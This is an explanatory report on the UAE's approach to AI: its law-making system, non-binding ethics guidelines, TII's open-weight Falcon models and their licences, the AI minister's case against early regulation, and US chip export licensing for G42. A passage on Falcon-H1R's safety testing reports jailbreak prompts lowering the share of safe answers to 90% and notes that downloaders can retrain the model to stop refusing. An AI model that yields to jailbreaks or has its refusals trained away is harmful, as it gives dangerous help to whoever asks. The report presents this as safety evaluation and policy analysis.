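# The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy: promotion first, no comprehensive AI law

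## An AI minister and a national strategy before any AI law, 2017 to 2022

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies on the Gulf that has made artificial intelligence (AI) a central aim of its economic policy. It appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017, has since funded its own language models, and is building one of the largest data-centre projects outside the United States. As of December 2026 it has no general AI law, though other laws, such as a data protection law and a cybercrime law from 2021, apply to some uses of AI.

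### How the UAE makes law

The rulers of the seven emirates form the Supreme Council, the highest federal body, which chooses the president. Below it, a federal Cabinet runs the government and drafts the laws. The country also has a 40-seat assembly, the Federal National Council (FNC), but it cannot stop a bill. Under Article 110 of the constitution, in the Constitute Project's English text, *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, the Cabinet sends a bill to the FNC, which may approve, amend or reject it. The bill then goes to the president and the Supreme Council. If the FNC has rejected it or made a change they will not accept, the president may still promulgate it with the Supreme Council's agreement.

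A federal decree-law is quicker. Article 113 allows the president and the Cabinet to issue one when the matter is urgent and the Supreme Council is in recess. They must submit it to the Supreme Council within a week, and the FNC is told only afterwards. At an event reported in the ministry's *Ministry of State for FNC Affairs Hosts Interactive Meeting on Federal Legislations* (2020), legislation expert Ahmed Al Shehhi listed three further instruments below laws and decree-laws: decrees, Cabinet decisions and ministerial decisions. The government can therefore make binding rules on AI without a statute, and much of the detail in any field comes from the Cabinet.

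The rulers appoint half of the FNC and choose the electoral colleges that elect the other half, according to International IDEA's *United Arab Emirates*. The UAE Embassy's *Political System & Governance* presents the FNC as a parliament that examines bills, advises the Cabinet and can question ministers. But the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report* (2026) reports that, in practice, the FNC approves the government's bills without objection after limited debate.

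Contesting a law in court is also hard for anyone outside government. Article 99 of the constitution lets an emirate challenge a federal law before the Federal Supreme Court, and lets any court refer a constitutional question that comes up in a case. It gives companies and citizens no direct route, so they would need a lawsuit in which the question arose and a judge willing to refer it to the Supreme Court.

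All this lets the government legislate quickly. In November 2021 it approved more than 40 new laws and amendments at once, on subjects including companies, copyright, electronic transactions, crime and online security. According to Al Arabiya's *UAE adopts its largest legislative reform in its history* (2021), 540 specialists from 50 federal and local authorities worked on the changes for five months, and more than 100 private organisations were consulted. The first entry in the table in *UAE Legal Reform* (2021), by the law firm CMS, is a federal decree-law. A government that can rewrite this much commercial and criminal law in five months could have written an AI statute too, so the absence of one is better explained by choice than by any difficulty in passing it.

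The UAE's 1971 constitution gives the federation exclusive power over some subjects, such as telecommunications and public health, and leaves to the emirates whatever it does not assign to the federation. Neither of its two lists of federal subjects names AI, so Dubai can issue its own AI guidance, and has done so. Article 121 also lets the federation decide how far financial free zones are exempt from federal legislation. Two such zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own civil and commercial law and their own courts, although federal criminal law still applies there. A federal AI law might not cover firms in those zones unless its drafters made sure to include them.

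### What a comprehensive AI law would be

A comprehensive AI law is one statute that sets duties for AI systems across all sectors. The usual model is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. It allows "high-risk" uses, for instance in hiring, credit and policing, but companies that supply these systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the systems comply before selling them. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter disclosure duties, and general-purpose models have their own set of duties. The Act does not regulate most other software. The heaviest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

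The EU has since delayed the core of its own AI law. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

The alternative to binding law is soft law, which consists of strategies, charters and guidelines that carry no penalty. A company that ignores a guideline on biased hiring software breaks no law by doing so, though it may still break discrimination or data laws. Up to 2022, almost all of the UAE's AI-specific policy was soft law. This was not unusual, since no country yet had a comprehensive AI law in force and the European Commission had only proposed its AI Act in 2021.

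### The minister and the 2031 strategy

In October 2017 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, appointed Omar Sultan Al Olama, then 27, as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Al Olama had worked in the Prime Minister's Office and served as secretary general of the World Organization of Racing Drones. The government launched its first AI strategy the same month. Its aims include better government performance and first place in the world for AI investment, according to the government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

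In 2019 the Cabinet adopted a longer plan, the *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. In its foreword Al Olama describes his remit as one "without pre-existing boundaries and constraints", but the strategy sets narrower tasks for his office: brokering partnerships with companies and universities, helping other ministries use AI in their projects, and training people. These tasks are promotional and don't include the power to license or fine anyone. In July 2020 he became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, a title that placed AI more firmly within economic policy.

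The strategy has eight objectives, seven of which promote AI: building a reputation as a destination for AI, deploying AI in priority sectors, growing local start-ups, using AI in public services, attracting and training talent, bringing in research capability, and supplying data and infrastructure. The eighth is to "ensure strong governance and effective regulation". The five priority sectors are resources and energy, logistics and transport, tourism and hospitality, healthcare, and cybersecurity.

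The best-known number in the document is AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra economic output, an increase of 26%. The government's analysts used the national accounts to estimate how much of each industry existing technology could automate, then calculated the gain if all of that automation happened. The figure is therefore the maximum gain under that assumption, not a target, and it isn't tied to any year. The consultancy PwC had reached a similar figure, AED 353 billion by 2030, by projecting annual productivity growth, and the strategy calls the resemblance "almost a coincidence". Nobody will be able to check in 2031 whether AI produced the AED 335 billion, because that would require knowing how large the economy would have been without it.

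Only a few of the strategy's aims can be checked. The government undertook to train a third of the country's STEM graduates in AI, about 2,000 students a year. It also aimed to train all senior government leaders, from directors-general up to ministers. Both aims can be checked by counting people, although there is no test for being "versed in AI". The strategy names no ranking or threshold for its ambition to be a world leader by 2031. For open data, it gives a baseline of 537 public datasets, compared with 1,280 in Turkey and over 10,000 in Canada, but no target.

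The strategy is more candid about jobs than its tone elsewhere suggests. Automation might affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and administrative services, around 125,000 of them held by Emiratis. About 70% of working citizens are in the public sector. The strategy proposes retraining, career advice and better labour-market data.

On regulation, the government promised a review by the UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which had members from every emirate. The council was to study national approaches to data management, ethics and cybersecurity, along with foreign legislation and global risks from AI. The rest of the eighth objective is diplomacy, including support for an international panel on AI similar to the UN's climate panel. The government did not promise a statute, and Al Olama explains the priority in his foreword, writing that being prepared for AI means "a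 lot more than developing legislation that responds to changes in the world". The arrangement also had a weakness from the start, because the council that reviewed the risks also oversaw delivery of the strategy and looked for places to use AI in government.

### Test licences, ethics guidelines and a university

The closest thing to AI legislation in these years was a federal law that the president, Sheikh Khalifa, issued in 2018. It authorised the Cabinet to grant temporary licences for testing new technologies, including AI, as reported in The National's *Sheikh Khalifa issues law on legislation for future technologies*. The Regulations Lab, or RegLab, opened under that law in January 2019 in partnership with the Dubai Future Foundation, a Dubai government body. The lab is meant for products that existing rules do not fit. The Cabinet licenses a trial for a limited time, and officials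 use what they learn to write or amend the permanent rules. The UAE government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE* describes the lab's purpose as anticipating future legislation.

This law has legal force, but its effect is to let a project proceed. It sets no requirements for the many AI systems that need no special permission, such as a bank's credit model or an employer's software for sorting job applications. RegLab's four areas were mobility, health, 3D printing and AI, according to Gulf News' *UAE's Reglab hailed as a pioneering experiment*. The UAE government's examples of licences include one for an electric cargo aircraft, in March 2023, and another for the parcel company UPS. The method suits aircraft well because nobody may fly one without a licence anyway.

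Dubai took a softer approach in the same month, when Smart Dubai, the office then in charge of the emirate's digital services, published an Ethical AI Toolkit of principles, guidelines and a questionnaire for developers to assess their own systems. Under the guidelines, AI should be fair, accountable, transparent and explainable. In the launch announcement by Smart Dubai (2019), its director general, Aisha bin Bishr, accepted that AI needed regulation but argued that the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules to govern it". Her office had consulted government departments and companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google, but the announcement mentions no consumer or civil-society groups.

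A year later, Smart Dubai's *AI self assessment tool has been used on 18 AI use cases* (2020) reported that developers had applied the questionnaire to 18 projects. Fifteen of these belonged to the Roads and Transport Authority, the one body that had made the toolkit mandatory for all its AI systems. The authority found ethical gaps it had previously missed. The result is modest and comes from the toolkit's own publisher, but it suggests that developers used the questionnaire mainly where they had to. Smart Dubai's officials hoped that the guidelines would become a blueprint for AI laws.

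Abu Dhabi meanwhile founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university devoted to AI, in 2019. The government had admitted in its strategy that the country was short of researchers, with 0.19% of the population working full-time in research, compared with 0.69% in South Korea. It had planned to make up the difference with visiting professors and a "virtual" institute. A university with its own faculty went well beyond that plan, and it shows that the state was ready to commit money early to research capacity.

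### Why promotion came first, and what it left open

The case for adopting a strategy before a law starts with timing. Dubai Future Foundation's *Emerging technology regulation request* warns that regulating too early may stifle inventions, while regulating too late may allow harm to people and markets. The UAE had more reason to fear regulating too early, because it had few AI companies of its own and was competing with London, Boston and Singapore to attract foreign ones. With about ten million people, it also has much less bargaining power than the EU, which can impose conditions because companies want access to its market of some 450 million.

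The legislative system also makes it less risky for the UAE to wait. Its Cabinet can watch what goes wrong elsewhere and then act within months, while a government whose parliament needs years to pass a statute may want to start early. The UAE state also owns much of the economy and can instruct its own companies without any statute.

That argument depends on the government finding out when something goes wrong. Where newspapers, campaigners and opposition politicians expose harmful systems, officials learn about them even if they don't want to. In the UAE, the law forbids speech that damages the country's reputation, as Bertelsmann Stiftung notes, and political parties are illegal. Being able to legislate quickly is less useful if officials hear about problems late, and it is least useful when the state itself runs the system at fault.

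Waiting also left companies and their customers unsure who pays when an AI system causes harm. The fullest official answer from this period is the UAE government's *AI Ethics*, a set of federal guidelines dated December 2022. They recommend that people be able to challenge significant automated decisions, that outside auditors check systems used for critical decisions, and that organisations investigate and redress harm. They assign responsibility to those who design, develop and deploy a system, never to the system itself, but leave open how to divide it among them.

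In one of the guidelines' examples, a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Customers can contest the decision before a human reviewer if they fill in a form justifying the challenge. This is sensible practice, but the guidelines are non-binding. If the bank offered no review, a rejected applicant could not use the guidelines to force it to provide one, and would have to find a right in banking, data protection or general civil law. If the fault lay in software the bank had bought, the guidelines would not settle whether the bank or the supplier should bear the loss.

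In the 2031 strategy, the government announced an official "UAI" seal for safe and ethical AI companies, which might have helped customers judge them. In December 2022 the AI Office was still developing the seal, along with guidelines for the government's own purchases of AI.

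## Falcon models and the officials' case against early regulation, 2023 to 2025

In December 2022, while the federal AI Office was still working on its seal for safe AI companies, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, began training a family of language models called Falcon. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and can then write, summarise and answer questions. TII is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a public body founded in 2020. An Amazon press release lists ten TII research centres, including ones for cryptography, robotics and directed energy.

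From 2023, the UAE was therefore both a developer and a possible regulator of AI. In speeches over the same years, its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, explained why he thought governments should be careful about regulating AI.

### Why a state gives away a language model

Private companies usually recover the cost of training a model by selling access to it. TII instead publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download them and run the models on their own computers. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) lists the official reasons as sharing knowledge, building a community of developers, and strengthening the UAE's position as a global AI leader.

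The last of these probably matters most. One objective of the 2031 strategy was to build a reputation as a destination for AI, and researchers are more likely to try a free model, write about it and consider working for its developers. The research council also sells services built on Falcon through AI71, a company it launched in November 2023. TII also set up a non-profit Falcon Foundation to promote open-source models.

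The free models have found some users. In 2025 the organisers of LiveRAG, a research contest in answering questions from documents, required every team to use Falcon3-10B, according to the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025). Since the teams had no choice of model, this is weak evidence of what developers would pick for themselves.

### How TII trained the 2023 models

Falcon 40B, released in May 2023, has 40 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. TII trained it on 1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Falcon 180B followed in September, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023). Training it took more than 15 times as much computing as Falcon 40B and used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, so the UAE's best-known model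 depended on American hardware. TII's model card, *Falcon-180B*, also gives a total of 3.5 trillion tokens, but its breakdown by source adds up to only 1 trillion, the figure for Falcon 40B. TII may have copied the table from the smaller model's card.

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, described how they cleaned it:

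1. They removed pages from a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, and others whose addresses contained suspicious words, to screen out fraud and adult content.
2. They extracted the main text of each page, leaving out menus and advertisements, and kept only pages in English. This left 48% of the original documents.
3. They discarded spam, repetitive pages and stray lines such as social media counters, which left 23%.
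4. They deleted duplicates, both exact copies and near matches. By the end they had removed nearly 90% of the archive.

The resulting dataset had about 5 trillion tokens, of which TII published 600 billion. Penedo and colleagues found that test models trained only on filtered web text did better than models trained on The Pile, a well-known curated collection. Many researchers at the time believed that a good model needed hand-picked sources such as books and technical papers. The finding was useful to the whole field, and other developers could build on it because TII had released part of the data.

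The team avoided machine-learning filters, except to detect language, because such filters can introduce biases. They screened for adult content only by web address. A hateful post on an ordinary website could therefore stay in the data if it was fluent and original.

TII does not list Arabic among the languages for these models. Besides English, it included text in ten other European languages, such as German, Spanish and French, and it warned on the Falcon 180B card that the model would not work properly in other languages. So the UAE's first well-known language model was of little use in the country's official language. Jais, another Abu Dhabi model, from the AI company G42, covered Arabic.

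In 2023, Falcon 180B reached 99.5% of the average score of Google's PaLM 2 Large on a set of standard language tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 70.6%, compared with 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.5% for GPT-4. Almazrouei and colleagues ranked it among the three best language models in the world. That ranking is now out of date, and the model's download page more recently listed 60 downloads in a month.

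### From royalties to a custom licence

TII changed its terms twice in 2023. The first licence, which TII (2023) issued in May, required businesses to get permission to use Falcon commercially and to pay a royalty, normally 10%, on any revenue above $1 million a year that came from the model. On 31 May TII dropped the royalty and moved Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use without payment.

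TII wrote a new licence for Falcon 180B. Cloud companies needed a separate agreement with TII before offering the model as a service. All users also had to follow TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which forbids breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiably false information to harm people, and defaming or harassing others.

In Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), Alek Tarkowski argued that the model's restrictions on harmful use and on hosting both break the accepted definition of open source. He saw some value in limiting harmful use but much less in limiting hosting. He also suspected that the hosting clause protected Amazon, which already offered Falcon 180B on its cloud, but he acknowledged that the terms of that partnership were not public.

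TII has kept to custom terms since then, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 contains the same four bans. The OSAI Index, a European catalogue of how open AI models are, classed the licence of the later Falcon-H1 as not open and found no training code for it. "Open-weight" is therefore a more accurate description of these models than "open-source".

### Smaller models, and where Falcon stands now

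TII never followed Falcon 180B with a larger language model. Falcon 180B needs at least 400 gigabytes of memory to run, far more than an ordinary computer has. Falcon2-11B was small enough to run on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes. Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found in *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* that it outperformed the older Falcon 40B. They had trained it for longer, on more than 5 trillion tokens.

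| Release | Largest model (parameters) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B, May 2023 | 40 billion | First widely used release |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 180 billion | More data and computing |
| Falcon 2, 2024 | 11 billion | Longer training, and a version that reads images |
| Falcon 3, December 2024 | 10 billion | Models for light hardware |
| Falcon-H1, 2025 | 34 billion | Hybrid design |
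| Falcon-H1R, January 2026 | 7 billion | Training in step-by-step reasoning |
| Falcon Perception, spring 2026 | 0.6 billion | Specialised in reading images |

Falcon-H1 is a hybrid that uses two designs for processing text side by side. The Transformer, the usual design, compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which is accurate but becomes slow and uses a lot of memory on long texts. Mamba, a newer design, reads in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. According to TII's *Falcon-H1*, the models can take in up to 262,000 tokens at once, compared with 2,048 for the 2023 models.

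In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) then trained a 7-billion-parameter version to reason through problems before answering. It solved 83.1% of problems in the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In their tests, it matched or beat several models two to seven times its size. It also produced text 20% to 100% faster than Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-8B when generating many long answers at once.

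These are TII's own comparisons, and the rival models date from 2025. In late 2026, Chinese developers lead the open-weight field with much larger systems, and no Falcon model is near the top. TII now competes on efficiency and on Arabic. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TII’s Latest Falcon-H1 Tops the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard* reports that Falcon-H1 Arabic led a public ranking of Arabic models in January 2026, again based on TII's own results. The newest release appears to be Falcon Perception, which TII (2026) says matches Meta's SAM3, a leading model for picking out objects in images.

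### What TII tested and what it left to users

In 2023 TII left most safety work to others. Almazrouei and colleagues said their work focused mainly on the base models, and they left alignment, the further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, for later. They cited a check that found about as much toxic language in the training data as in comparable datasets, but noted that it covered rude or disrespectful text and missed social bias and other harm. They strongly recommended that users add guardrails and test for bias and harm themselves before deploying a model.

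This advice is reasonable for a research model, but it was not binding. Under the May 2023 licence, users alone were responsible for deciding whether a use was appropriate, and TII accepted almost no liability.

Falcon-H1R came with much fuller safety testing. Chaabane and colleagues gave the model 81,970 prompts from publicly available safety tests, many of them written to trick it into harmful answers. A classifier from Meta rated 98.19% of the final answers as safe and roughly 1,500 as unsafe. On a set of 50 "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals, the share rated safe fell to 90%.

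The model's written reasoning did worse, with 92.6% rated safe. The team does not regard this gap as a failure, because a model may need to discuss a harmful request to work out why it should refuse. They suggest that organisations could show users only the final answer. That may work for a company running a chatbot, but people who download the model can read all of its reasoning, including any dangerous details. They can also retrain it to stop refusing, and tests of the original version are of little use in predicting how the retrained one would behave.

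### The officials' argument

Al Olama has never set out his case against early regulation in one place, but his speeches between 2023 and 2025 add up to a fairly clear argument:

1. AI is many different things. A self-driving car needs different rules from a language model, he said in October 2023, according to Cabral, in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*.
2. Governments should therefore make rules for particular uses. "Instead of attempting to govern the technology, we can govern the use cases," he said at the same event, as quoted in Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*.
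3. Officials must understand AI before they regulate it, and countries cannot do so in isolation. He made both points at Davos in January 2024, as reported in GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*.
4. Too much regulation can hold a society back for centuries. His example, in November 2023, was an Ottoman ban on the printing press.
5. The UAE should therefore speed up the use of AI and regulate only where it has to.

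He stated the conclusion in two speeches in April 2025. In the first, he called "acceleration" the country's ethos but added that it should not compromise regulation for the sake of innovation (Economy Middle East, *Dubai AI Week*). In the second, two days later, he described himself as "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary" and warned against overdoing it (Abbas, 2025, *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry*).

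He does not oppose all regulation, and he has sometimes sounded alarmed. In the October 2023 speech, he said that governments had to address the risks now to prevent a "big catastrophe" and that waiting 20 years would be too late, but he did not say how long a wait would be acceptable.

In September 2024, Al Olama told technology entrepreneurs in Dubai, "Our job is to enable you." He had just said that technology experts would decide the future of AI, rather than "technocrats and bureaucrats like myself". The remark comes close to a claim made by officials in many countries, that good regulation enables innovation, but he was talking about the role of government in general, according to Combs in *Dubai's tech experts, not technocrats will decide AI's future, says minister*.

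Al Olama is right that different uses of AI need different rules, but a comprehensive law can contain separate rules for cars and chatbots. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets most of its duties by use. His argument rules out only identical requirements for every AI system, which the EU has not adopted either.

The argument that officials must understand AI before regulating it is weaker in the UAE than in some other countries. By January 2024 the UAE had a ministerial post for AI that was more than six years old, a university devoted to AI, and a state laboratory that had trained one of the world's largest open models. Few governments had more expertise to call on. The argument can also justify waiting indefinitely unless there is some test of when officials know enough.

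### The printing press and the motor car

Much of the case's emotional appeal comes from the comparison with the printing press. Hetzner (2023), in *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, reported Al Olama's version, in which calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared false copies of the Quran, and the sultan's advisers did not know what the technology would do. The Middle East then "banned it for 200 years". Hetzner dates the ban to 1515, under Sultan Selim I.

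Historians are much less certain that Ottoman sultans banned printing. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz examined the evidence for the supposed decrees and found that nobody had produced their text. The story rests largely on later accounts by European writers. She regards the ban as unproven, though not disproven.

A ban on all printing is also hard to reconcile with what people printed. Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. Muslims did start printing in Arabic script late. In 1727, the sultan allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to print books in Ottoman Turkish, but not religious works, so the state did control printing to some extent. But a restriction in the 1720s doesn't prove a ban in 1515. Other explanations for the delay include the difficulty of making Arabic type and a thriving trade in handwritten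 books.

Even if the story were true, it would be a poor guide to AI law, because it is about a total ban, which is much more restrictive than a duty to test a hiring system or explain a loan decision. The comparison is a fair warning against prohibiting a technology until governments understand it, but few have proposed doing that with AI in general.

In April 2025 Al Olama cited another example, Britain's over-regulation of motor vehicles in the 1800s. This one has better historical support. An act of 1865 limited road locomotives to 4 miles per hour, and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, about 20 years before the first petrol cars, and did not exempt light vehicles until 1896. But the act regulated one particular use of a technology, which is the kind of rule Al Olama prefers. It did damage because Parliament took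 so long to update it. The UAE's government can change its laws in months, so it has less reason to fear that mistake.

### Can rules for uses cover a downloadable model?

Falcon is a hard case for Al Olama's approach because people can run it on their own machines. A company that offers a model through its own website can watch for misuse and close accounts, but TII cannot see what people do with their copies of Falcon. It also cannot recall the model, since deleting the files from its website would leave existing copies in place.

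Rules on how a model is used still work for many of these copies. If a bank in Dubai used Falcon to decide on loans, its regulator could inspect the system and order changes, no matter who made the model. Someone running a copy at home to write fraudulent messages is much harder to find, especially in another country. Fraud is already a crime, but police would usually learn of it only after someone had lost money.

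TII's use policy has the same weakness. It doesn't provide for monitoring, so TII would have to learn of a violation from someone else. The hosting clause for Falcon 180B offered a little more control, because TII could have required cloud companies to check for misuse as a condition of its agreements with them, but those checks would not have covered people who ran the model themselves. The policy also fits poorly with the claim that nobody can govern the technology itself, since its four bans apply to the model whatever the use.

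For an open-weight model, the best time to impose safety requirements is before release. A government could require certain tests, publish the results or have outsiders check them, without knowing how people will use the model. The EU has some such duties for general-purpose models. TII, which belongs to the state that would have to regulate it, chose the tests and wrote the licence for Falcon.

The practical risk from Falcon is probably small for now. Stronger open-weight models are available from other countries, so someone seeking to misuse a model would gain little from choosing Falcon. That supports Al Olama's point about international cooperation, because strict rules for Falcon alone would do little to reduce misuse worldwide. This argument would weaken if TII released a model that could enable harm beyond what existing models allow.

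## US chips, G42 and the Stargate UAE campus, 2023 to 2026

The UAE trained Falcon on American chips rented through Amazon's cloud, but it also wanted large data centres at home. These needed Nvidia's best chips, and since 2023 exporters have needed the US government's permission to send those to the UAE. As a result, the US government sets some of the strictest conditions on AI in the UAE.

The main Emirati company involved is G42, which made the Arabic model Jais. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed investment company, and Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology. An Emirati official who wanted to restrict G42 would therefore have to oppose one of the most powerful men in the country.

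### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. For most of this period, a sale to the UAE went through these steps:

1. The exporter classified the product. Advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them have their own entries on the US control list.
2. It checked the destination and the buyer. The UAE belonged to a group of countries that the US restricted over missile technology, and advanced chips for that group needed a licence. The same requirement applies to companies with a parent in China, wherever they are, so a Chinese firm's Dubai subsidiary cannot avoid it.
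3. It applied to BIS, naming the final recipient and the users.
4. BIS refused the application or approved it, usually with conditions on security and reporting.
5. After delivery, the owner needed authorisation again to send the chips to another country or transfer them to someone else within the UAE.

These steps track hardware. Someone who rents computing time over the internet never receives a chip, so the US also needs data-centre operators to check who their customers are.

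### G42's break with China and Microsoft's investment

G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and invested in Chinese firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials worried that US technology could reach China through G42. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. The company rejected the allegations about its ties to China.

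By then G42 had begun to cut its ties with China in favour of the United States. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both countries. In February 2024 the company said its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. Outsiders can check whether a company has sold shares or replaced servers, but not whether its staff still share knowledge with former partners.

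Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board, as reported in Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a binding contract between two private companies, which they wrote in consultation with both governments. According to Microsoft, it commits them to meet or exceed US standards on:

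- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on customers' identities

Microsoft has since spent much more on its own operations in the country. In November 2025 it put its total spending for 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion. It expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion of this by the end of 2025, including the G42 stake and more than $4.6 billion on data centres. It planned to spend the remaining $7.9 billion from 2026, including more than $5.5 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure.

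### From the 2025 agreement to the first deliveries

When President Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a framework for cooperation on AI. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, meaning the transfer of chips to unauthorised users. It also agreed to work with the US on customer identity checks. The new campus's computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

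Reports about these deals often mix up chips that officials have announced, licensed and delivered. The table keeps them apart.

| Date | Recipient | Number of chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden's licences | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Delivered |
| May 2025 | Several buyers | Hundreds of thousands | Announced |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Licensed |
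| Autumn 2025 | Nvidia's customers in the UAE | Not published, worth billions of dollars | Licensed |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed |
| May 2026 | Projects tied to G42 and Stargate UAE | Not published | First shipment delivered |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42 and eight US companies | No limit stated | Licence no longer needed |

Microsoft's numbers are A100 equivalents, not counts of chips. The A100 dates from 2020, and the September licences were for the newer GB300. Nvidia's published speeds for one common type of calculation make a GB300 about eight times as fast as an A100, so 60,400 A100s would equal only about 7,500 GB300s. Microsoft did not publish its own conversion. The approval was still politically notable because Trump had said that Nvidia's top chips would not leave the United States, as the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s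 top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) pointed out.

The autumn approval came after months of negotiation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had complained about delays in agreeing how much the UAE would invest in the US, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. Washington was therefore using the licences to secure investment as well as to protect technology.

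G42 got its own licence on 19 November 2025, on condition that it meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was still discussing those requirements with the company when it announced the approval, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Two months later, Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, urged the department to publish the requirements. He mainly wanted chipmakers and data-centre operators to know what to expect, but publication would also let outsiders judge whether the requirements were strict.

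The first shipment reached the UAE in May 2026. The country's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced it without saying how many chips it contained, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE Advances AI Ambitions with First Nvidia Chip Shipment* (2026). More deliveries were due in the following months. Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, later reported deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Aleria's expansion included a data centre in the US, so some of those chips may not be in the UAE.

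### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced most of this case-by-case licensing with a list of approved recipients. The list, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), has three parts:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- **G42 and its cloud company, Core42.** Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list.
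- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence for advanced chips. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that MGX still needs a licence for each transaction.

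The law firm also notes that BIS did not define what it would mean for G42 to become a US company. It could mean moving the headquarters, selling a majority of the shares or something less. Days after the rule took effect, G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. A minority sale would leave Sheikh Tahnoun in control, so it might not be enough to make G42 a US company.

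The change was unusually generous. According to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, the UAE is the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the international export control regimes. A former Commerce official told her that the administration would no longer be able to debate sales to companies like G42. The old system was slow, but it let officials object to each application. Approved buyers now face that scrutiny only when they join the list or renew their place on it.

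### The campus and Stargate UAE

The largest project that depends on these chips is the UAE-US AI Campus, which the two presidents unveiled in May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres on 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. At full capacity, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

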